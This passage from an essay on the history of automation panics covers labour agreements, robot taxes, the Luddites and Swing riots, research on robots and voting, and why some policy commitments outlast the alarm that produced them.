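In 1979 the Trades Union Congress, the national federation, urged its member unions to negotiate "new technology agreements" under which employers would consult before installing equipment, avoid redundancies and share the gains through shorter hours. Unions signed a few hundred, mostly for office staff. The agreements depended on the unions' bargaining power, which collapsed soon afterwards as unemployment rose, passing three million in 1982, and new laws restricted strikes. Britain now had the mass unemployment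 the film's viewers had feared, but few people blamed the microchip. Most economists blamed the recession, high interest rates and a strong pound.

In France, the alarm came from two senior officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc. Their report to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on the "computerisation of society" was published in 1978 and sold widely. They expected banks and insurers to need up to 30% fewer staff within ten years. They still wanted France to computerise quickly because they thought foreign competition would otherwise destroy more jobs and because they feared dependence on IBM. The report strengthened the case for the telephone service's plans for Minitel, a network of home terminals that ran nationally from 1982 until 2012.

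A less famous French measure has lasted better. A law of October 1982, part of the new Socialist government's wider labour reform, required firms to consult their works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, before introducing important new technology. The duty still exists, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools because it had started using them before the consultation was over.

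Barry Jones, a Labor member of Australia's parliament, was the politician most committed to the forecast. In *Sleepers, Wake!* (1982), he argued that people would live far longer and might work a good deal less. He wanted income support that would let them choose whether to stay in the workforce. His party won office in 1983 and made him science minister, a post he held until 1990. In that year's edition of the book, he noted that the government had not pursued a basic income. The clearest change came in 1984, when Australia's industrial tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the unions, that employers must tell workers and their unions about major changes, including changes in technology, and discuss the effects with them. The country's national employment awards still contain such a clause.

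American experts made equally bleak forecasts but drew a smaller political response. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1983 that many people would lose their jobs to machines over the next 30 to 40 years, creating "massive problems of unemployment and dislocation". ITIF recounts that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson quoted him a year later and urged leaders to give up full employment as a goal. Forty years after Leontief's forecast, in 2023, American unemployment was below 4%.

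### Scandinavian rules on new technology

Norwegian metalworkers began studying computers in the early 1970s, well before the microchip alarm. With help from the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, their union worked out what it wanted from the systems that managers were buying. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general agreement on computer-based systems. It required employers to inform workers about these systems early and in plain language, and it let workers elect a "data shop steward" to deal with the subject. A 1977 law also gave employees the right to be trained in the systems that planned their work and to take part in designing them.

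Under Sweden's Co-Determination Act, in force since 1977, employers must negotiate with the union before making any important change, such as installing a new production line or scheduling program. They can go ahead if the talks fail. Danish unions and employers signed a technology agreement in 1981 and made it part of their general cooperation agreement in 1986.

These rules still apply. Norway replaced its 1977 law in 2005 but kept workers' right to take part in designing systems, and the main agreement between unions and employers for 2022 to 2025 still had a supplement on technology. Sweden's act and Denmark's cooperation agreement also remain in force. It is harder to judge how much workers gain from them, since a right to be consulted is weaker than a veto, and workers with the right to elect a data steward may never elect one.

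None of these rules depends on a forecast of job losses. A Swedish employer has to negotiate over a new machine whether it will remove forty jobs or none, so the absence of mass unemployment gave nobody a reason to repeal the duty. The motive also differed, since Scandinavian unions in the 1970s were campaigning for more democracy at work in general, including a say over computers. Their agreements are therefore weak evidence about what a panic can produce, but better evidence of what workers can get before one, while they still have bargaining power. West Coast dockworkers had used their bargaining power in the same way in 1960.

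### The 47% estimate

Much of the alarm of the 2010s goes back to a September 2013 working paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They reported that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation.

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not. They then took nine measures from a government database of job descriptions to represent three things they thought computers did badly: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and dealing with people. An algorithm trained on the 70 labelled occupations used these measures to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk, and together they employed 47% of US workers.

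The number therefore describes what was technically possible. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and politics, and they did not count new jobs. But they suggested that the high-risk occupations might be automatable within "a decade or two", and treated the probabilities as a rough timeline. Journalists who wrote that robots would take half of all jobs misread the paper, though Frey and Osborne had partly encouraged that reading.

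In 2016 the OECD published a rival estimate by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, which put 9% of jobs at high risk on average across 21 countries. They used the same 70% threshold as Frey and Osborne but looked at what individual workers said they did. Frey and Osborne had given retail sales staff a 92% chance of automation, but Arntz and her colleagues found that only 4% of these workers did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Almost the whole gap between 47% and 9% comes from whether the estimate is based on job titles or on individual workers' tasks, so a minister could not use either figure to predict how many people would become unemployed.

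### Robot taxes and commissions

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on rules for robots that raised the possibility of a robot tax and a basic income. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted a version without the tax, by 396 votes to 123. Even if it had backed the tax, the Parliament could only have asked the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission opposed the idea. One of the Commission's vice-presidents, Andrus Ansip, said a country with such a tax would drive technology companies elsewhere.

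The next day Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known argument for the idea. He said that the state taxes a factory worker who earns $50,000, so it should collect a similar amount when a robot takes over the work. The British Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn called for a robot tax later that year, and in 2019 Bill de Blasio proposed charging large companies five years of taxes on each job they automated away.

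Every version of the robot tax has faced two practical objections. Nobody has a good definition of a robot that includes a welding arm but leaves out a spreadsheet or a dishwasher. And the economist Yanis Varoufakis pointed out that after twenty years of automation, no official can say what a human would have earned in a job no human does. ITIF objected more broadly that a tax would slow the productivity growth that raises incomes. South Korea came closest to acting. In August 2017 its government moved to trim a tax break for firms that invested in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although the firms were still getting a subsidy.

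Washington's position on automation changed mainly because a new administration took office. In December 2016 Barack Obama's White House published a report urging stronger unemployment insurance and more training in preparation for AI. Three months later Donald Trump's treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI taking jobs was "not even on our radar screen". Also in 2017, three historians of automation briefed members of Congress on earlier automation panics.

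Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur with no record in politics, built a campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination on the forecast that most politicians ignored. He said automation had already destroyed millions of factory jobs and would soon reach truck drivers and call centres, and he proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month. He left the race in February 2020. Weeks later the pandemic closed much of the economy, and Congress sent most adults a one-off $1,200 as pandemic relief, not as a response to automation. Yang later founded the Forward Party, which concentrated on electoral reform.

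The most common response to the automation panic of the 2010s was to set up a commission on the future of work. Most of these commissions had finished by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Body | Began | Reported | When ChatGPT appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Work Commission, Britain | 2016 | December 2017 | Closed, but a research institute that grew out of it was active |
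| Global Commission on the Future of Work, International Labour Organization | 2017 | January 2019 | Closed |
| Future of Work Task Force, Washington State | 2018 | December 2019 | Closed |
| Task Force on the Work of the Future, MIT | 2018 | November 2020 | Closed |
| Future of Work Commission, California | 2019 | March 2021 | Closed |
| AI observatory, German labour ministry | 2020 | Continuing | Active |

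Germany also passed a law, in force since June 2021, that lets a works council bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when a firm introduces AI. Like the French and Norwegian rules, it relied on an institution that already had members, legal powers and a place in every large firm.

### Where the pattern of the 1960s fails

Alarm did not track unemployment as closely in any of these episodes as it had in the 1960s. British politicians became alarmed about the microchip in 1978 but had largely stopped talking about it by the time more than three million people were out of work. The pandemic drew attention away from automation before anyone could tell whether the alarm of the 2010s was justified. High unemployment does seem to make leaders willing to spend money, as in 1933 and 1962.

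The 1960s commission also gave an official judgment on whether the alarm was justified, which none of the later inquiries did. The bodies of the 2010s mostly said that work would change and that people would need new skills. Nobody disputed this, which may explain why they had so little lasting effect. The commission's 1966 report, by contrast, included costed proposals, and union and business leaders had argued over its text.

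Governments outside the United States also had less interest in retraining people whom machines had already displaced. The British government bought chips and taught children to program. France shortened the working week by an hour in 1982 and lowered the pension age to 60, partly to share out jobs, much as the New Dealers had hoped retirement would do. The 1930s were the only time a majority in either house of the American Congress voted to make people work less because there was too little work. When the Senate did so in 1933, about a quarter of the labour force was unemployed, and hardly anyone was worried about producing too little or falling behind a foreign rival.

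## What did governments do when machines did destroy livelihoods?

In early nineteenth-century Britain, machines ruined whole trades within a generation. Kennedy and Johnson mainly faced a forecast, while Parliament faced losses that had already happened, but workers did not get more help as a result. Courts had protesters hanged, and MPs held repeated inquiries into the distress but gave the workers almost nothing.

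### The frame-breaking law

As well as smashing machines, the Luddites petitioned, organised public protests, and wrote to officials and industrialists, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The government responded mainly to the smashing. It sent troops to the affected areas, and in February 1812 it asked Parliament to replace transportation with death as the penalty for breaking stocking frames, the knitting machines of the hosiery trade. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, one opponent warned that the change might take men's lives without stopping the offence.

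Parliament passed *The Frame Breaking Act* anyway. The Act is dated 20 March 1812 and was due to expire on 1 March 1814. Parliament replaced it in 1814 and again in 1817, with *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*. After a special court sat in York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men and transported others. The unrest did produce a commitment that Parliament kept renewing, but that commitment was to protect the machines rather than the workers.

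### The hand-loom weavers

Far more people lost their livelihoods in weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how, in a few decades, a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions, displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers. One weaver told a Commons committee that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797. By 1834 he earned 5s. 6d., though he worked two hours a day longer. His weekly pay had once bought 281 pounds of flour and now bought 81. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records his case in an 1835 debate, in which one MP replied that a whole weaving family could still earn about 25 shillings, more than a farm labourer.

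Weavers had wanted a legal minimum wage since at least 1808, when a committee called the idea "wholly inadmissible in principle". In 1811 another committee considered giving them public money. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* shows that the committee lamented the distress, which it blamed on falling sales of cotton goods, but refused because it thought grants to one group would raise "expectations unbounded in extent". By 1827 MPs could no longer blame only bad trade. The Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* acknowledged that the change from hand looms to power looms was transforming some manufacturing districts.

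In 1835 supporters of the weavers asked permission to introduce a bill that would set up local boards to fix wages. The Commons refused by 129 votes to 41, so MPs never debated the bill's details. Charles Poulett Thomson, the president of the Board of Trade, said that a government that fixed wages in one trade would have to fix them in all. He wanted the House to end the weavers' "delusion" at once.

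John Bowring, an MP with many weavers among his constituents, made a better argument against the bill. If a board set the rate at 10 shillings, he argued, a starving weaver who could find work only at 9 would take it. Weaving was easy to learn and the trade was overcrowded, so many people would have been in that position. If the boards had somehow enforced the rate, employers would have had another reason to buy power looms.

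The refusal to give the weavers money is harder to defend. William Gillon, who supported the bill, reminded the House that it had recently voted £20 million to compensate West India slave owners for abolition. He offered to second a grant of the same size to the weavers. Another supporter said that 800,000 people lived by weaving, so £20 million would have been £25 each, or about 21 months' pay at 5s. 6d. a week. No minister took up the offer. Another MP pointed out that Parliament already kept up the price of corn, which protected landowners from the competition that weavers were supposed to accept.

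Parliament went on investigating, and the inquiries became a reason not to help. In July 1837 the House voted for a royal commission on the weavers. That December John Fielden, a mill owner and MP, complained that no commissioner had yet set out and that the weavers had been before Parliament for five years without redress. According to Hansard, Thomson replied that he had opposed the commission because it would raise false hopes, and that he now hoped its report would "set the question at rest". Hansard also records that in 1844 Lord Dalhousie told the House of Lords he would have opposed a new committee on silk weavers because Parliament had inquired into their case so often.

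### Threshing machines and the vote

Farm labourers in the south and east of England turned to violence on a larger scale. Many of them relied in winter on threshing, or beating grain from its husks by hand, which could provide up to half of their income for the season. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began a wave of arson and machine-breaking that spread across 45 counties and became known as the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

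Bad harvests, low wages and the loss of common land also contributed to the riots, so it is not obvious how much the machines mattered. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located threshing machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

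Caprettini and Voth used soil type to address the possibility that farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort the comparison. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Those parishes had about as much unrest as others before 1830 but fewer riots afterwards.

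By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That overstates the effect of each actual machine, because the records missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of those. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

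The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work could more easily find another job. Caprettini and Voth treat this as suggestive, but it fits what happened to telephone operators, who were hurt more by losing their jobs where the local economy was weak.

The government sent in troops, and special courts sentenced 252 people to death. The authorities executed 19 of them. The riots may still have slowed the spread of machines. In an earlier version of their study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The published paper's abstract and conclusions omit this finding, so it is weak evidence.

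The riots also affected who could vote, though not in the rioters' favour. The general election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won there by the Whigs and their allies, who favoured reform, by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference, and the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

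Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the rise in the reformers' share, from 42.9% to 56.6%. This estimate seems to imply closer to a third, since the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which comes to about 4.5 of the 13.7 points. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large, and the larger of these would explain the whole rise.

In a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how MPs voted on the reform bill in March 1831, when it passed by one vote. Violence in towns had some influence on their votes, but rural violence did not, and peaceful campaigning mattered more than a theory based on threats would predict. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a landowner with burning haystacks nearby had more to fear than an MP in London.

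Aidt and Franck were testing a theory about commitment, in which rulers can break a promise of money once rioters have gone home but find it much harder to take back the right to vote. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote from roughly 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The new voters owned or rented property of some value, and farm labourers did not get the vote. Three years later the reformed House of Commons refused the weavers' bill.

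### Robots and votes

American workers who lost their jobs to industrial robots could vote. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other causes of job loss, they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its existing industries and how quickly those industries were adopting robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Nationally, this amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or roughly 400,000 jobs over the period.

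That is a small part of a workforce of about 150 million, but the losses were concentrated in places such as Michigan. A study of Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced factory employment there too, but that new service jobs made up for the loss.

Automation's political effect appeared in votes for candidates who blamed job losses on other things. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more over Mitt Romney's 2012 result in places where robots had affected manufacturing more. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before 2016. However, Trump won each of those states by less than one point, so almost any influence on voters could have decided them. In western Europe, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found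 that people more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) notes that they also found a much smaller rise in support for the radical left.

### Why workers seldom blame the machine

Radical-right parties mostly promise to restrict immigration and trade rather than automation. Ladreit ran an experiment to find out why there is so little demand for action on automation itself. She gave 2,977 Americans a news story about a food company laying off 20% of its staff. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others read a version that gave no cause.

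People who read about machines became more worried about American jobs in general, but no more worried about their own. They were also more likely to think the company was justified, and no more likely to support government intervention. But about three quarters of the sample supported retraining and financial aid for people who had lost their jobs, so support had limited room to grow.

When the story gave no cause for the layoffs, respondents who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to want tariffs and limits on immigration. The difference disappeared when they read that machines were responsible. Some of the anger at foreigners may therefore come from workers who do not know why they lost their jobs. Politicians can easily blame a foreign factory, but when a plant closes after years of falling orders and new equipment, there is rarely one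 obvious cause.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages could turn worry into action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, and others read none. Of those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject.

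The optimistic message lowered willingness to sign a petition by 3 percentage points, and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic message raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but did not raise willingness to sign. Only about 3% of all participants signed a petition on the website. When the researchers surveyed some participants again about two months later, the messages no longer affected their policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues suspect that parties avoid the subject partly because nobody knows who will win and lose. But reading a paragraph is a much weaker experience than losing a job, and the survey took place before most of the recent advances in AI.

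### Voters who would slow the technology

Some voters want restrictions on the technology itself. MIT Sloan Management Review cites a 2017 Pew survey in which 85% of Americans favoured limiting robots to hazardous work. ITIF said that survey's questions were leading, but experiments have also found support for restrictions. Nicole Wu used news stories similar to Ladreit's and found that reading about automation increased demand for restrictions on companies' use of new technology. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the main tasks of their own occupations. According to Battiston and colleagues, the workers became more supportive of automation taxes and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. This suggests that people may react differently to seeing a machine do their own work than to reading about one doing someone else's.

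Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, showed 932 people in Britain, Germany, Chile, India and China pairs of imaginary algorithms and asked which one in each pair to ban. The algorithms varied in features such as privacy, discrimination and the risk of unemployment. At worst, the respondent and people like them faced a significant risk of losing their jobs. The economic effects strongly influenced their choices. Respondents had to ban one algorithm from every pair, so the experiment shows which algorithms they disliked more, but not whether they would ban any if given the choice.

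### The size of the harm and the power of the harmed

Governments did not help in proportion to the harm. The hand-loom weavers were hurt more than any other group in this history, but they received only inquiries. The West Coast dockworkers won their deal before most of the harm had happened, because employers needed their consent.

Workers elsewhere could sometimes block new machines. Chinese craft guilds still controlled their trades in 1876, when a company tried to open a steam cotton mill in Shanghai. The guilds opposed the mill so fiercely that local officials refused to support the company. Frey thinks British guilds had lost this kind of influence by the time factories arrived, which is one reason the government could side with the manufacturers.

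British MPs also had sincere economic reasons for refusing to fix wages, and Bowring was probably right that fixing them would have failed. But the same Parliament protected landowners with the Corn Laws. MPs seem to have applied their free-market beliefs mostly when the people asking for an exception were politically weak.

The size of the harm still matters, because widespread losses can give the victims power. When the Senate passed the thirty-hour bill in 1933, every state had voters who wanted work. The 400,000 or so jobs lost to robots were too few and too concentrated to have the same effect. Those losses did matter in close elections, but the workers' votes mostly went to candidates promising to act on trade and immigration. Power helps to explain whether governments respond at all, but the kind of response also depends on what displaced workers and the politicians seeking their votes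 blame for the losses.

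## Why do some commitments outlast the alarm that produced them?

The commitments that outlived an automation panic were mostly useful to people whether or not the forecast was right. Retired people wanted pensions whatever machines did to employment, and economists wanted figures for output per hour. The Labor Department replaced its Office of Manpower, Automation and Training within a few years, but this supports the explanation only if federal offices usually last longer.

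### How long federal bodies last

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that only 15% of the federal organisations that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, which supported the old belief that government agencies never die. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found nearly the opposite. Of the 426 agencies it lists as created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

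Much of the disagreement comes from where each man started counting. Kaufman began with organisations that already existed in 1923, so he missed any agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945. Data from *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) show how large this effect can be. The paper traced 63 federal organisations set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 34 lasted no more than 12 years and 20 lasted at least 50. Of all 63, 43 (68%) lasted less than 50 years, compared with only nine (31%) of the 29 that survived their first 12.

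Kaufman also looked only at organisations within executive departments, where they tend to be safer from abolition than outside, and many of those he studied performed basic functions of the state.

The two men may also have been counting different events. Lewis treated an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even when some of its staff and work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it moved the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Such replacements are common. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) classified 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, of which 973 were replacements and only 312 were endings without a successor.

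A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined the federal domestic programmes that Congress had created since 1971, rather than the agencies that run them. According to the political scientist Eric Patashnik, who described the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programmes would do one or the other within a decade.

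Lewis attributes many agency terminations to changes in the party in power. An agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about two thirds when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both Congress and the White House when the agency was created and the other party later controlled both.

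Of the 47 New Deal bodies that had ended by 2007, 83% closed under a Democratic president and Congress, the party that had created them. The 1960s automation bodies seem closer to this pattern, since Johnson's own Labor Department replaced the manpower office. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) offers a reason why supporters might close an agency. Politicians cannot know in advance whether a new agency will do its job, and closing one is costly and hard to undo, so they wait for evidence.

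These studies are less informative about automation panics than their size suggests. Lewis left out advisory bodies, so his figures exclude the labor-management committee and the national commission. The longshore agreement and the Armour fund were private. The manpower office is the only body from the 1960s panic that clearly belongs in a count of agencies, though retraining and trade assistance fit the study of programmes.

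### Why interest fades and programmes stay

Anthony Downs wrote the classic account of fading alarm in 1972, and Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces a long extract. In his account, experts worry about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public, who at first expect a quick solution. Then people learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some grow discouraged, others become bored, and a newer problem draws attention away. Downs expected this pattern mostly with problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population.

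The British alarm about microchips fits this account well, because ministers and journalists moved on to other subjects while unemployment was still rising. The American alarm of the 1960s fits badly. It faded as unemployment fell below 4%, which gave people a good reason to worry less even if they had not grown bored with the subject.

Downs also claimed that the institutions created at the height of an alarm "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of Johnson's war on poverty. Richard Nixon began dismantling it the year after Downs's article, and a successor agency replaced it in 1975. Peters and Hogwood support a weaker claim, that governments keep working on the problem but often through new bodies. In five policy areas where they could compare the decades before and after the peak, changes to federal organisations were on average 66%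 more frequent afterwards.

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is more useful for explaining which measures governments adopt while the alarm lasts. He thought adoption required three things at once: a problem that people recognise, a workable solution, and politicians with a reason to act. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe this "policy window" as often fleeting. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so it helps to have one ready.

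Federal retraining is a good example. Pennsylvania already had a programme that Congress could copy, and the recession and Kennedy's election made a national law possible.

The thirty-hour week is harder to explain with Kingdon's theory. In 1933 the country had mass unemployment, the unions had a bill ready and the Senate passed it, but it never became law. The politics were probably not right, because Roosevelt thought the bill too rigid. But if Kingdon's defenders can decide that afterwards, they can explain any outcome.

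Kingdon was mainly explaining how measures begin, but his idea also applies to why some last. A solution that is ready when the alarm starts must have attracted supporters for some earlier reason, and they are likely to remain when the alarm ends. Germany had old-age insurance 46 years before the American Social Security Act. The Triple Revolution memorandum's proposal to license the speed of cybernation had no such history, and it attracted few supporters beyond those alarmed about automation.

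A policy can create groups that benefit from it and then defend it, a process called policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) cites the pensions that Congress gave to Civil War veterans. After Congress made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand still better ones. In Sweden, the government let unions administer unemployment insurance, which gave workers a reason to join and made the unions stronger. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is another strong example. Patashnik and Zelizer call it a tremendous political success, but add that it did not lead Congress to cover other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

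Social Security fits this explanation best among the responses to automation, since pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Trade Adjustment Assistance does not fit, because Congress let it close to new applicants in 2022 even though it had covered millions of workers. Displaced workers probably make a poor lobby. They are scattered across the country, few think about the programme before they lose their jobs, and those who find new work have little reason to keep campaigning. Vocational schools, by contrast, had students to teach every year, and their lobby had helped write the 1962 retraining law.

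Beneficiaries can also provoke opponents. Pierson describes how American regulation in the early 1970s covered many industries at once, which encouraged firms that had lobbied separately to organise together. He also admits that in 1993 nobody knew how common policy feedback was.

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines why Congress passes reforms and then lets them unravel. It argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy, which makes it difficult to go back. Promising people a benefit may not be enough to make a reform last. In 1988 Congress added benefits to Medicare but charged older people for them immediately. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, they protested at paying at once for benefits that would come later, and Congress repealed the law. Governments that prepare for job losses before they happen face the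 same difficulty, and nobody yet knows who the beneficiaries will be.

The West Coast longshore agreement shows both halves of Patashnik's argument. Employers reorganised the ports around new machinery, so restoring the old limits on loads and gangs would have meant undoing expensive investments. The guaranteed 35-hour week required no comparable investment, and it disappeared from the next contract. The retraining law is the exception, because the federal government still pays for training even though the law left the vocational schools in place.

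### Comparing the commitments

The explanations above suggest that a commitment might last longer if it has a basis in statute, funding that does not depend on a fresh vote each year, and an organised group that benefits from it. It might also last longer if it is useful even when mass unemployment never comes, and if the government has a way to restart it should job losses come later.

| Commitment | Statute | Secure money | Organised beneficiaries | Useful if the forecast fails | Way to restart | Outcome |
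|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on cotton machinery, 1933 | Yes, for two years | Little needed | Mill owners | Yes, to restrain output | No | Supreme Court ended it in 1935 |
| Social Security, 1935 | Yes | Yes, a payroll tax | Pensioners | Yes | Not needed | Lasted |
| Productivity statistics, 1940 | Yes | No | Unions, later also economists | Yes | Not needed | Repurposed |
| West Coast longshore agreement, 1960 | No | For the length of the contract | Registered dockworkers, employers | Yes | At each new contract | Lasted, but lost its guaranteed week |
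| Retraining law, 1962 | Yes | No | Vocational schools | Yes | Only by new law or funding | Repurposed |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 | Yes | Until it expired | Unions, but weakly | Yes | Only by new law | Closed to new groups in 2022 |
| National commission, 1964 | Yes, temporarily | No | None | Little | No | Ended in 1966, as planned |
| Scandinavian technology rules, 1975–81 | Some laws, some agreements | Little needed | Unions | Yes | Apply to each important change | Lasted |
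| Future-of-work commissions, 2016–21 | Mostly no | No | None | Little | No | Closed |

All the commitments that lasted or changed purpose would have been useful even without mass unemployment, and all had an organised group behind them. But the cotton limits, which a court struck down, also had both features, and trade assistance had them to a lesser extent. So these features may be necessary, but they were not always enough.

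Judging usefulness risks hindsight bias, because anyone can find a use for an institution that still exists. A fairer test is what people wanted from it at the beginning. Retraining passes because Pennsylvania wanted it before the national alarm, and productivity statistics pass because the Bureau of Labor Statistics was already measuring output per hour in the 1920s. Trade assistance also passes, since imports were going to displace workers regardless of automation, but it still closed.

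Commitments seem to last longer when they are written into law, though the longshore agreement lasted without a statute. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. New Deal bodies created by law had lasted 37 years on average by 2007, compared with 23 for the rest. The eight created by presidential or departmental order averaged 8.5 years. But when Boin and colleagues controlled for other differences between the bodies, neither of these New Deal results was statistically significant, so the bodies created by law may have lasted longer for other reasons.

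Secure funding mattered less than one might expect. Congress has voted on the budgets for retraining and for the productivity statistics for decades without ending either. But it changed how much it spent and on whom, which was enough to move retraining away from displaced workers.

Sunset clauses, which end a law or body on a set date unless legislators renew it, have had mixed effects. Boin and colleagues found that the 11 New Deal bodies with some such limit lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that a fixed end date may quiet critics, who see no point in attacking a body that is about to close. Parliament twice replaced its temporary law against frame-breaking, while Congress let trade assistance reach its end date.

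History provides the least evidence about ways to restart a programme, because almost nobody built one. The Scandinavian rules come closest, since the duty to consult begins again with each important change, whatever the unemployment rate. No government in these episodes set a measurable trigger that would automatically reopen a programme when displacement rose.

### Five predictions

The following predictions come from the episodes before 2022, so those episodes cannot independently test them. Each prediction could be wrong, and the cases that already count against it show how likely that is.

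1. Alarm about automation follows a rise in unemployment and fades soon after unemployment falls. This describes the United States in the early 1960s well. It would be wrong if alarm took hold while unemployment was low or falling, or lasted for years after it fell. The American alarm of the 2010s did take hold that way, and the British alarm of 1978 came before most of the rise in unemployment and faded before the fall. Since two of the four modern episodes went against it, this is the weakest of the five.

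2. Governments hold inquiries and pay for training before they restrict the use of machines. In the 1960s Congress held hearings, then funded retraining, and never reached restrictions. A national law limiting what machines may do, passed before either of the other steps, would count against this. The United States produced something close to one in 1933, when the cotton code limited machine hours two years before the government's large study of re-employment began. Saving jobs was probably not the mill owners' aim, but the Senate had voted for the thirty-hour week that spring with exactly that aim. The Scandinavian rules also came without a retraining programme to lead the way, although they require consultation and do not forbid anything.

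3. Bodies that depend on a single forecast lapse when it does not come true. Most of the future-of-work commissions had closed before ChatGPT appeared. New Deal relief agencies behaved similarly once the emergency had passed, lasting about 8 years on average against 31 for other New Deal bodies. The commissions are weaker evidence than they look, because their founders gave most of them an end date. A better test would be a permanent body whose only subject is job losses from machines. If it still had staff, money and the same task ten years after the alarm faded, the prediction would be wrong. Germany's AI observatory, which opened in 2020, may turn out to be such a case.

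4. Bodies that meet a lasting need survive, often with a different purpose. Social Security kept its purpose, while retraining and the productivity statistics changed theirs. Trade assistance counts against the prediction, because imports were still costing workers their jobs when it closed. So does the Office of Technology Assessment. Members of Congress still needed technical advice in 1995, but the new Republican majority stopped paying for it. Lewis's findings suggest that the prediction will do worst when an opposing party has just won both Congress and the White House, though the Republicans who closed that office held only Congress.

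5. When displacement does come, the programmes built for it have gone or are serving someone else. Car workers discovered this in the early 1980s, when the retraining system mostly served people on low incomes. They did have trade assistance, however, even if the first payment usually took more than a year to arrive. France is a clearer counterexample. A court was still enforcing its 1982 rule on consulting works councils in 2025. The prediction therefore applies better to programmes that need money and staff than to legal duties on employers, which cost a government little to keep.

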